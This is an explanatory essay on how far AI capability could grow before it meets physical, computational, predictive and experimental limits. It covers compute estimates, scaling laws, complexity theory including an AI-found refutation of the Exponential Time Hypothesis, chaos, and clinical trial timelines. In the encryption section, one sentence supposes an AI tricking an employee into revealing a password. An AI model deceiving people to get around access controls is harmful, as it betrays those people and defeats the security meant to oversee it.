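No machine could ever use all of this, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could reach only about 5 percent of the galaxies we can see. If present physics is roughly right, a mind with infinite speed or memory is impossible in our part of the universe. But these bounds are so far above any existing machine that they do not help us decide whether the limit on intelligence is a little above human level or vastly above it.

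### Forethought's estimate of the room left

The research organisation Forethought tried to estimate how far AI could go before it met practical physical limits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Forethought, 2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, measures the distance in orders of magnitude of effective compute:

| Source of growth | Main steps | Room in orders of magnitude |
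|---|---|---|
| Better software | Catch up with the brain's efficiency at learning (5), then go beyond it (4 to 10) | About 12 |
| Better chips | From 10¹³ calculations per joule to 3 × 10¹⁹ | About 6 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity, then 3,000 times as much energy | About 5 |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | A billion times as much energy again | About 14 |

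Adding these up gives 12 orders of magnitude from software alone, rising to 18 with better chips, 23 with more chips on Earth and 32 with the whole output of the Sun. Forethought deliberately leaves out regulation and other human obstacles, and accepts that progress could slow long before reaching these limits.

The estimate for chips starts from Landauer's limit of about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Forethought assumes that one calculation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which leaves room for energy efficiency to improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. This assumption is optimistic for ordinary circuits, because multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes several hundred logic gates, and most of them discard information. At 300 erasures per calculation, the room for improvement shrinks to about 5 orders of magnitude, though reversible circuits could increase it again. Forethought expects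 only about two orders of magnitude of improvement if chips are still made the way they are today, based on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

The estimate for production looks cautious at the top end. Forethought put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 percent. The world generates about 3.5 trillion watts on average, so 0.2 percent is 7 billion watts. The Sun's output is about 5 × 10¹⁶ times that, or nearly 17 orders of magnitude more. Forethought arrives at 14 orders of magnitude partly because it assumes AI gets only 10 to 30 percent of the energy and rounds down. AI's electricity use has also grown since then, which leaves less room for further growth. The figure for energy captured on Earth is less cautious, because increasing humanity's total energy supply 3,000-fold would mean capturing about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

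### Redoing the software figure

The software estimate compares a machine's training with a human lifetime of learning. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years. In 2025 Forethought assumed that a future GPT-6 would need 10²⁹ operations to train, and that each operation would be about as useful as one in a brain. On these assumptions, the AI would be about 100,000 times less efficient at learning than a person.

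Forethought added another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because the brain is probably far from the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study and often learn from poor material, and brains evolved within biological limits. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The assumed training run now looks much too large. Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed the figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and Radar Digital reported them in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

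With 10²⁶ in place of 10²⁹, the gap between the AI and a human lifetime is two orders of magnitude instead of five. The room for better software becomes 6 to 12 orders, with a midpoint of 9:

| What improves | Forethought's total | Revised total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 9 |
| Software and chips | 18 | 15 |
| Software, chips and production on Earth | 23 | 20 |
| Software, chips and production with all the Sun's energy | 32 | 29 |

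The revision assumes that a Claude model trained with about 10²⁶ operations is as capable as the GPT-6 in Forethought's comparison, where GPT-6 stood for an AI that had learned as much as an adult human. If today's models still fall short of that in important ways, the gap is larger than two orders of magnitude.

The revision also assumes that 10²⁶ is the right figure for the best models. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as initial training. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. His guess of 3 × 10²⁶ for an early version of Fable would raise the revised software figure from 9 to about 9.5.

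The brain's computing speed is the least certain number. If the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, a human lifetime comes to 10²⁷ operations, and the AI would already be learning more efficiently than a person. Better software could then add only 3 to 9 orders of magnitude of improvement.

Assuming a smaller training run changes the starting point but not the limit. In both versions, the best possible software could learn what an adult knows with between 10¹⁴ and 10²⁰ operations. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would need a little over a day for 10²⁰, which is at least imaginable, but only a tenth of a second for 10¹⁴, which is hard to believe. With 10¹⁴ operations and 100 million words to learn from, the software could spend only a million operations on each word, while a model with 100 billion parameters spends about 600 billion. The top of Forethought's range for software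 is therefore doubtful with either starting point.

### How fast software is using up the room

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become six times as efficient each year. They placed many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. At that rate, progress would cover nine orders of magnitude in less than 12 years, compared with about 19 years at the older estimate of three times a year.

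Running a finished model is getting cheaper too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and software together cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work by a factor of at least four each year. If that continued, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years.

The pace may have risen recently. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its researchers guessed that the cause was help from AI.

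A single yearly rate of software progress is a simplification, because an improvement in software doesn't save the same share of computing at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a new design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. Measuring the design only on large runs would overstate its benefit for small ones. Davidson concludes that this only slightly weakens the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. The problem matters more for an estimate that spans nine or twelve orders of magnitude, because nobody has measured these savings over such a range.

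### Why effective compute is not intelligence

Twenty-nine orders of magnitude more effective compute would not make an AI 10²⁹ times as intelligent. Scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, show how slowly one kind of performance improves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

C is the computing power used in training. L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A loss of one bit per word means the model typically gives the right word a probability of 1/2, and a loss of two bits means 1/4. L∞ is the loss that remains however much computing power the developer uses, because nobody can predict every word a person will write. A sets the size of the avoidable part of the loss, and the exponent α determines how fast that part shrinks as C grows.

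The exponents are small. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published results and finds values of about 0.05 to 0.07 when researchers assume that there is no floor. For one set of results, adding a floor of 0.92 bits per word raised the exponent to 0.12 and made the formula fit almost perfectly. Suppose that a model has a loss of 1.2 bits per word and follows that curve:

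| Training compute | Loss in bits per word | Typical probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.20 | 44% |
| 10 times as much | 1.13 | 46% |
| 1,000 times | 1.04 | 49% |
| A million times | 0.97 | 51% |
| A billion times | 0.94 | 52% |
| No limit | 0.92 | 53% |

Improving software by nine orders of magnitude, the full amount in the revised estimate, would raise the typical probability from 44 to 52 percent. The other 20 orders of magnitude could add only one more percentage point.

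The data are seldom sufficient to determine where the floor lies. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted one family of language models with and without a floor, and the exponent changed by a factor of nearly two. *Predict before you train* (2026) applied the same kind of formula to models of particle collisions. The task has a floor above zero, but 136 measurements across ten levels of computing power were not enough to locate it. The exponent also depends on the type of data. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), with the floor set close to zero, one type of model had an exponent of 0.144 for images combined with text and 0.073 for text alone.

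A small fall in loss may require a large gain in ability. A model has to follow the reasoning to predict the next line of a proof or the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story, but such words are a tiny share of all text. A model could therefore get much better at predicting them while its average loss hardly changed.

Ability can also rise with no fall in loss at all. Kaplan notes that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. He compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's own index, which combines many tests of ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for OpenAI's models:

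| Model | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best, but o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scores 12 points higher. The companies measure loss on different data, so their losses are only really comparable within one company.

The relation between loss and ability has become harder to interpret since then. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models in November 2026, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found two distinct periods. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, both from the slow period, differed little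 in loss, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. According to Radar Digital, measures of ability have not sped up to match the faster fall in loss since early 2026. Researchers disagree on the reason, and Ord suspects that the sudden bend in OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured loss.

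## Problems that more computation does not solve

Even with 29 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, an AI still could not solve some problems. The number of steps needed to solve a problem can grow faster than any computer could as the problem gets larger. Some forecasts require more precise measurements than any instrument can make, and some scientific questions require experiments that take years.

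### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

Suppose someone is choosing dinner guests under a list of conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". Each condition has three parts, and the guest list must satisfy at least one part of every condition. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT and treat it as the standard hard problem. Checking a proposed guest list is quick because it takes only one reading of the conditions, but finding a list that works may be very slow. With n people there are 2ⁿ possible lists, so each extra person doubles the number.

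P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can *check* in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku as examples. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true. Some problems have turned out to be easier than they looked. Researchers knew from the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP, and three computer scientists in Kanpur proved in 2002 that it is also in P.

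Most researchers suspect that P and NP differ, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). The computer scientist Bill Gasarch gives his reasons for thinking so in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Many people have looked for a fast method for 3-SAT and failed. A fast method would also solve every other problem in NP, because each can be translated into 3-SAT, and Gasarch finds this more convincing than the failures. He says that neither reason is a proof.

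The table compares how quickly the work grows under different formulas:

| Steps for n variables | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ (polynomial) | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| 2^(n/log n) (an illustration only) | 34,000 | 10³⁰ | 10²²⁷ |
| 1.307ⁿ (best guarantee for 3-SAT before October 2026) | 4 × 10¹¹ | 10¹¹⁶ | 10¹¹⁶³ |
| 2ⁿ (trying everything) | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰¹ | 10³⁰¹⁰ |

By Lloyd's formulas, the ordinary matter in the observable universe could have performed about 3.5 × 10¹²¹ operations since the big bang. Trying every guest list for 500 people would take about 10²⁹ times as many operations. The 1.307ⁿ method would exceed the universe's total at about 1,050 people. Gaining 29 orders of magnitude of computing power would let an AI add only 96 people to the largest dinner it could plan by trying everything, or about 250 with the better method.

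The time needed to solve some problems is certain to grow exponentially with their size. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this in 1981 for perfect play in a version of chess on ever larger boards. Their result doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, and no redesign of the player can avoid it.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P and NP differ, 3-SAT can't be solved in polynomial time, but it might still take much less than exponential time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every method for 3-SAT takes at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed constant above 0. If the hypothesis holds, researchers might still lower the constant in the exponent, as they had done for decades, but they can't make it shrink towards zero as n grows.

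Hundreds of papers relied on the hypothesis, but Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field, had publicly doubted it for years. He said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt vindicated when it was disproved.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found a method that refutes it. Fortnow gives the running time as roughly

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

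The O notation hides a constant factor. As n grows, the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n, so it eventually drops below cn for any fixed c. The method also counts the solutions rather than only determining whether one exists. Human researchers soon simplified the argument, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 2^1,051 steps for n = 1,000 variables, more than the 2^1,000 needed to try every possibility. The result falls below 2ⁿ only when there are more than 65,536 variables.

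The real constants are far worse. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many conditions as variables, the threshold was about 2^33,858 conditions, which Majdoddin lowered to about 2^420, or 10¹²⁶. The observable universe could store only about 10¹²³ bits, so it could not hold even the smallest problem on which the method would be worth using.

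Majdoddin also explains why the threshold is so high. Anthropic's method turns a formula into a network of tables, splits one enormous sum over the network into many sums that each take less computation, merges groups of tables, and repeats. Each repetition lowers the exponent by a constant factor but squares the number of nodes the network needs. Majdoddin proves that a broad class of methods built this way can't give a speedup on general 3-SAT problems below about 2^6,000 variables, whatever their constants.

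Even if someone found a much better method, one that took 2^(n/log n) steps, large problems would remain out of reach. At n = 1,000 it would need about 10³⁰ steps, which would take tens of millions of years on a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. A million chips could finish in about 50 years if the work divided perfectly. At n = 10,000, no computer possible under known physics could finish.

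### What survived

Most of the research that relied on the refuted hypothesis survives with slightly weaker conclusions, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, although a *WIRED* headline called decades of computer science research "irrelevant" after the refutation. They return to a hypothesis from 1990, which rules out methods that take 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 2^(n^0.99). The new methods don't violate it, because √log n grows more slowly than any positive power of n. Where the refuted hypothesis ruled out solving a problem in much less than 2^√n steps, the 1990 hypothesis rules out solving it in 2^(n^0.49).

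The improvement also helps with only some problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that benefit, such as finding the largest group of people in which no two know each other. Problems whose solution has to form a connected whole apparently don't, since the obvious translation into 3-SAT needs too many extra variables. Fortnow says the same of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The best general method for it still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps.

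Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, derives that an ordinary computer can do the work of any machine that always guesses correctly, without guessing itself. If the guessing machine checks its guess in t steps, the ordinary computer takes slightly less than exponential time in t. For the travelling salesman problem, however, t is much larger than the number of cities, so this doesn't beat the existing method.

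The refutation shows why a conjecture should not be treated as a limit on superintelligence. Experts had tried for decades to beat exponential time, and machines did it. Two other conjectures in Gasarch's post were refuted the same month. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams reduced the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, working from a proof found by an Anthropic model. On a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 percent of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead. Refuting an assumed limit may therefore leave a problem almost exactly as hard as before.

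### Why the worst case often doesn't matter

All these results concern the worst case, the hardest problem of a given size. According to lecture notes from MIT, programs often solve SAT problems very efficiently in practice, though some still take exponential time. Engineers use such programs to check chip designs with millions of variables. People design a chip's parts to work together, so fixing one variable often settles thousands of others.

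A nearly perfect answer is often good enough too. Researchers have found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns and proved that it is at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible one. A delivery company would gain almost nothing from the perfect route, since traffic alone would change its costs by more than 0.05 percent.

Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) in some simplified models, yet real proteins fold in our cells all the time. Evolution presumably kept the ones that fold reliably. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts many of their shapes well because it has to handle only the proteins that exist, not the hardest possible cases.

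Encryption relies on problems chosen because they are hard in nearly every case, not just the worst case, so a superintelligence might not be able to break a well-designed cipher. Impagliazzo told AFP, in Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, that the refutation doesn't threaten computer security, but that work building on it might force people to strengthen their encryption. Even unbreakable encryption wouldn't stop an AI that could trick an employee into revealing a password.

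### What quantum computers would change

A quantum computer can be in a combination of many states at once, but it can't try every answer and read off the right one. A measurement returns only one result, so an algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out. This works extremely well for a few problems. Peter Shor found in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers in polynomial time, which would break much of the encryption on the internet. But factoring has a special structure, and few researchers think it is as hard as 3-SAT.

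Quantum computers offer a smaller gain for blind search. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds one item among N in about √N steps, and Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better without using some structure in the problem. Trying every guest list for 1,000 people would take about 2^500 steps (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰) instead of 2^1,000, so a quantum computer could handle about twice as many people in the same number of steps. Quantum computers couldn't solve the halting problem either, because ordinary computers can simulate them, though very slowly.

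Quantum computers would probably help science more by simulating molecules and materials. These behave quantum mechanically, and the amount of computation an ordinary computer needs to simulate them exactly often grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast

A mind with unlimited computing power would still need to know the present to predict the future. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers from a printout. The computer had stored one number as 0.506127, but the printout gave 0.506. The two runs looked the same at first, but the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days, and in the second month they stopped resembling each other.

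Small errors grow like this in any chaotic system. If an error starts at size e and doubles every d days, its size after t days is

e · 2^(t/d)

If a forecast is useless once its error reaches E, setting the two equal gives the forecast horizon:

t = d · log₂(E/e)

Lorenz's rounding error was 0.000127, which takes about 13 doublings to grow to 1. At four days per doubling, that is 52 days, which fits what he saw.

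Now suppose that errors in temperature double every two days and that a forecast is useless once it is 6.4 degrees out:

| Error in today's measurements | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 12 days |
| 0.01 degrees | 19 days |
| 0.0001 degrees | 32 days |
| 0.0000001 degrees | 52 days |

Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of every thermometer adds 6.6 days to the forecast. Doubling the forecast's range requires squaring the ratio of the final error to the starting error. For a forecast a year ahead, the starting error would have to be about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the final one. No thermometer could achieve this, because the random motion of the molecules in a litre of air makes its temperature fluctuate by about a billionth of a degree. Even an error that small would grow by repeated doubling to 6.4 degrees in about two months.

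Better measurements also require a finer simulation. Halving both the grid spacing in all three dimensions and the length of the time steps takes 16 times as much computing. If each halving of the error extends the forecast by two days, a billion times as much computing extends it by about 15 days, and only if the instruments improve enough to match.

How far ahead anyone can predict depends on the system. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because errors in the planets' positions grow only about tenfold every ten million years. Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would make its place in its orbit impossible to predict after roughly 100 million years. Averages can also be predicted further ahead than details. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a particular day in 2050, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than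 January.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

If errors doubled at a fixed rate, better instruments would always extend the forecast horizon, however slowly. Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather has a horizon no instruments could extend, because small errors double faster than large ones. An error in the position of one cloud might double within an hour, while an error in the position of a storm takes days to double.

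Suppose an error in patterns half the size of the largest weather systems takes five days to spoil the forecast for the largest. In the standard theory of turbulence, each further halving of pattern size reduces the time an error takes to spread to the next size up to about 63 percent of the previous time. The next halving therefore adds 3.1 days to the forecast horizon, and the one after it adds 2. Instruments that captured patterns ten steps down would give a horizon of 13.4 days, but capturing ever smaller patterns could never extend it past 13.5 days. The gains shrink toward a limit, as in Chalmers's example. Lorenz himself estimated horizons of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for storms, and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

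He used a simplified model of turbulence, and nobody has proved that the real atmosphere behaves this way, but detailed simulations support him. Tobias Selz, Michael Riemer and George Craig estimated in 2022 that perfect measurements would extend today's forecasts for the middle latitudes by only four or five days. Cutting measurement errors by 90 percent would achieve nearly all of that gain.

AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of calculating the physics, seemed at first to contradict this. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model. They worked backwards from the weather that occurred to look for small changes to the starting conditions that would have produced better forecasts. Those changes reduced errors at ten days by 86 percent on average, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

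The two-week limit on weather forecasting now looks less certain than it did, but there are two reasons not to treat it as refuted. First, when Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, errors fell by at most 21 percent. This means much of the improvement came from cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes. Second, Selz and Craig found in 2023 that very small errors in Pangu-Weather don't grow rapidly the way they do in physical simulations. GraphCast may also lack this growth, known as the butterfly effect, and would then appear to have no limit even if the atmosphere has one.

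### Whether unpredictability limits intelligence

Neil Lawrence, quoted in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016), argues that unpredictability limits intelligence. He says that uncertainty builds up as we look further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps, and that reducing the errors in our models takes exponentially more computation. Because good decisions depend on predictions, he concludes that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

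Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that humans may be far from them. For example, the best human forecasters in one large tournament were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. He also doubts that an AI would need long to pass the human level.

I think Sotala is right about this.

Any mind can predict only so far ahead, but within that horizon a better mind can still forecast more accurately and choose better. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who give poker and warfare as examples of activities that are very uncertain but still reward skill. Someone with a 52 percent chance of winning each even-money bet can't predict the result of any one bet, but has an 89 percent chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets and a 99.997 percent chance after 10,000.

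Lawrence's argument is strongest for plans that depend on a long chain of particular events. Kahneman and Klein ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Neither a human forecaster nor a superintelligence with the data available in 1870 could have predicted that all three would be male.

However, an agent can often control a system that it can't predict far ahead. Suppose a navigator can measure a ship's position to within 100 metres, and any error in the ship's course doubles every two days. Without corrections, the ship could be 100 kilometres off course after about 20 days. If the navigator measures and corrects every two days, the ship stays within about 200 metres of its course for the whole voyage. The measurements don't have to become more precise, because each forecast only has to be accurate until the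 next correction.

Chaos can reduce the force needed to steer a system, because a small push can have a large effect later. In the early 1980s NASA used small engine burns and several passes by the Moon to send an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet that it didn't have enough fuel to reach directly. But steering requires some way to act on the system in time, which nobody has for an earthquake, and it is much harder when other agents are pushing in different directions.

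### Experiments that take time

Thinking alone can't settle which of two theories is true if both fit everything observed so far equally well. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could think of general relativity as a hypothesis after seeing three frames of a falling apple. Even if it could, the same frames would also fit Newton's theory. To test one theory against the other, astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to measure how much the Sun bends starlight.

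The wait for experimental results is often longest in biology. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalized their vaccine's design two days later. The first volunteer received a dose in March. The main trial began in late July with about 30,000 people, and the first results came in mid-November, ten months after the genome was published. An AI that designed the vaccine in a second would have shortened that time by only two days.

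Part of the wait was for immunity to develop. Participants received two doses four weeks apart, and the researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose. They then had to wait until enough people had caught the virus for a statistical comparison. The first analysis used 95 cases, 90 of them among people who had received a placebo. Ten times as many participants would have produced that many cases about ten times as fast, but would not have shortened the first six weeks.

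A challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for chance infections, could have shortened the statistical part further. It might have taken about eight weeks instead of sixteen, with six weeks for the doses and two to see who became infected. But it would have exposed volunteers to a dangerous disease and been too small to reveal rare side effects. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one person in 100,000, researchers would need to vaccinate about 300,000 people.

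### How much better design and simulation can save

Clever design can greatly reduce the number of experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 samples contains the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and the only test is to grow it in a dish. The bacterium divides about every 20 hours, so one cell takes about 19 days to become ten million. Testing the samples one after another could take 52 years, while testing them all at once takes 19 days and 1,000 dishes.

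Ten dishes are enough to identify the infected sample. Each sample is numbered in binary, and a little of it goes into the dishes that match the 1s in its number. The dishes in which bacteria grow then give the number of the infected sample. Nine dishes can't be enough, because nine yes-or-no results distinguish only 512 possibilities. No intelligence could use fewer than ten dishes without other information about the samples, and the result would still take 19 days.

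A new kind of measurement can remove the wait. Modern tests look for the bacterium's DNA and give a result in about two hours, but they can't show whether a new treatment has cured a patient for good. Most relapses occur within a year after treatment ends, so researchers must follow patients for about that long unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts relapse.

Early signs that a treatment works can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. When researchers ran a trial that counted deaths, patients taking two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on placebo. A superintelligence might choose better early signs than people do, but it would need data from long trials to confirm that those signs predict the outcome.

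Simulation can replace some experiments, though a detailed simulation may be slower than the experiment itself. A computer simulating the atoms in a protein typically advances in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. At a million steps a second, roughly the pace of the fastest specialised machines, one second of the protein's motion takes about 32 years to simulate. Adding processors helps only up to a point because each step depends on the one before.

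AlphaFold can predict in minutes the shape of a protein that might have taken a laboratory months or years to determine. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades. An AI could probably build similar shortcuts in other fields with enough data, but where nobody understands the mechanism or has the data, someone has to do the experiments first.

Ageing research is a field of this kind, and Genewein and colleagues don't assume that even a superintelligence could cure ageing. Mice live for two to three years, so three rounds of lifespan experiments, each building on the last, would take six to nine years. Ord's generation time is the same constraint in AI research. Researchers can run a round in about three weeks with the tiny worm *C. elegans*, but worms are much less like people than mice are, and a drug that extends worms' lives may not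 extend ours.

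## Whether human experts are already near a practical ceiling

Limits on computation, prediction and experiment apply to human experts too. If experts already work close to those limits in most fields, an AI with billions of times our computing power might do most jobs only slightly better than we do. If experts are far below the limits, machines could improve for a long time before they mattered.

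### The case for a ceiling near human level

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence consists of many abilities, which different minds combine in different ways, so there is no single scale on which a machine could be far above us. For example, a squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects machines to beat us in many ways, but he doubts that any one machine will beat us in all of them, because a design that is better at one thing is usually worse at another. He also argues that intelligence is probably finite, since no physical quantity we know of is infinite, and he asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum.

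*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), finds Kelly's case unconvincing. One weakness is that one mind can surpass another in nearly every ability, as an adult surpasses a toddler. Designers must make trade-offs when resources are fixed, but a machine with a thousand times the memory and chips has more resources to allocate. Another weakness is that a finite limit can still be very far away. Kelly gives speed as an example of a finite quantity, but light travels about 24 million times as fast as the fastest sprinters, who reach a little over 12 metres a second.

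François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued against an intelligence explosion in another 2017 essay. He relied partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, three coin tosses have eight possible sequences, and any rule for guessing the third toss from the first two is right for exactly four of them. Chollet concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

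Yudkowsky replied that the world doesn't present all possible problems equally often. A coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row, for example, will probably land heads again. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). This rule is more general than a fixed estimate of 73 percent because it can learn the bias of any coin. People are more general still, because they notice the repeating pattern in HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule only learns that about a third of the tosses are heads. Some minds are therefore more general than others in our world, and the theorem gives no reason to put humans at the top.

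Chollet also argued that if brains were the main limit on what people achieve, those with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable, and they don't. He thought our environment and culture hold us back more than our brains do. Yudkowsky answered that human brains differ too little to test this. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, and it can't have contained a complicated new mechanism. If a mechanism needs ten genetic parts and half the population has each part, only one person in 1,024 has all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts. Complicated brain machinery must therefore be common to nearly everyone. By Chollet's reasoning, the fact that the cleverest chimpanzees can't build a rocket would show that no animal can.

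This seems a good answer to Chollet's inference. It shows that the range of human ability is poor evidence about the ceiling, but it gives no estimate of how far above us the ceiling is.

Chollet put the case differently in several posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion. He now describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares improving it to making a ball rounder instead of making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvements hardly matter. He accepts that smart people fall slightly short of the bound and that machines have advantages in speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools.

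Suppose the ratio measures how much a mind learns from each example. If the best possible learner needs five examples of something and a person needs ten, no machine can be more than twice as good as a person by this measure. But nobody knows whether the real numbers are close to these, and Chollet offers no measurement in the posts Smith quotes. People might also be close to the limit on learning from examples while using far more computation than necessary. Forethought estimates that software could become 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than a brain, but this estimate is about computation, so it could be right even if Chollet is right about examples.

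Smith had suggested something similar in 2025, that people may be close to the theoretical maximum at judgement and at drawing patterns from sparse data. That would explain why Terence Tao sounds superhuman when he discusses mathematics but like any bright person when he discusses where to have lunch. Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who says that an hour's conversation with Claude Fable 5 shows it to be smarter than your ten smartest friends, yet finds the arrival of superintelligence "incremental". But conversation is a weak test. An amateur chess player could talk to the world champion for an hour without noticing the gap in their chess skill, though it would be clear within 20 moves of a game.

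Smith also argues that AI could transform science even if its intelligence levels off near ours. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of language and made little progress. Language models now write fluently, though nobody can state the rules they follow. Biology or economics may contain similar regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but simple enough for a machine to use. If so, a large team of people couldn't replace the machine, because they would have to explain the pattern to one another in words.

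### Tasks with little room for improvement

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most testable case for a nearby ceiling. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they claim that few real-world tasks leave much room to outperform trained humans.

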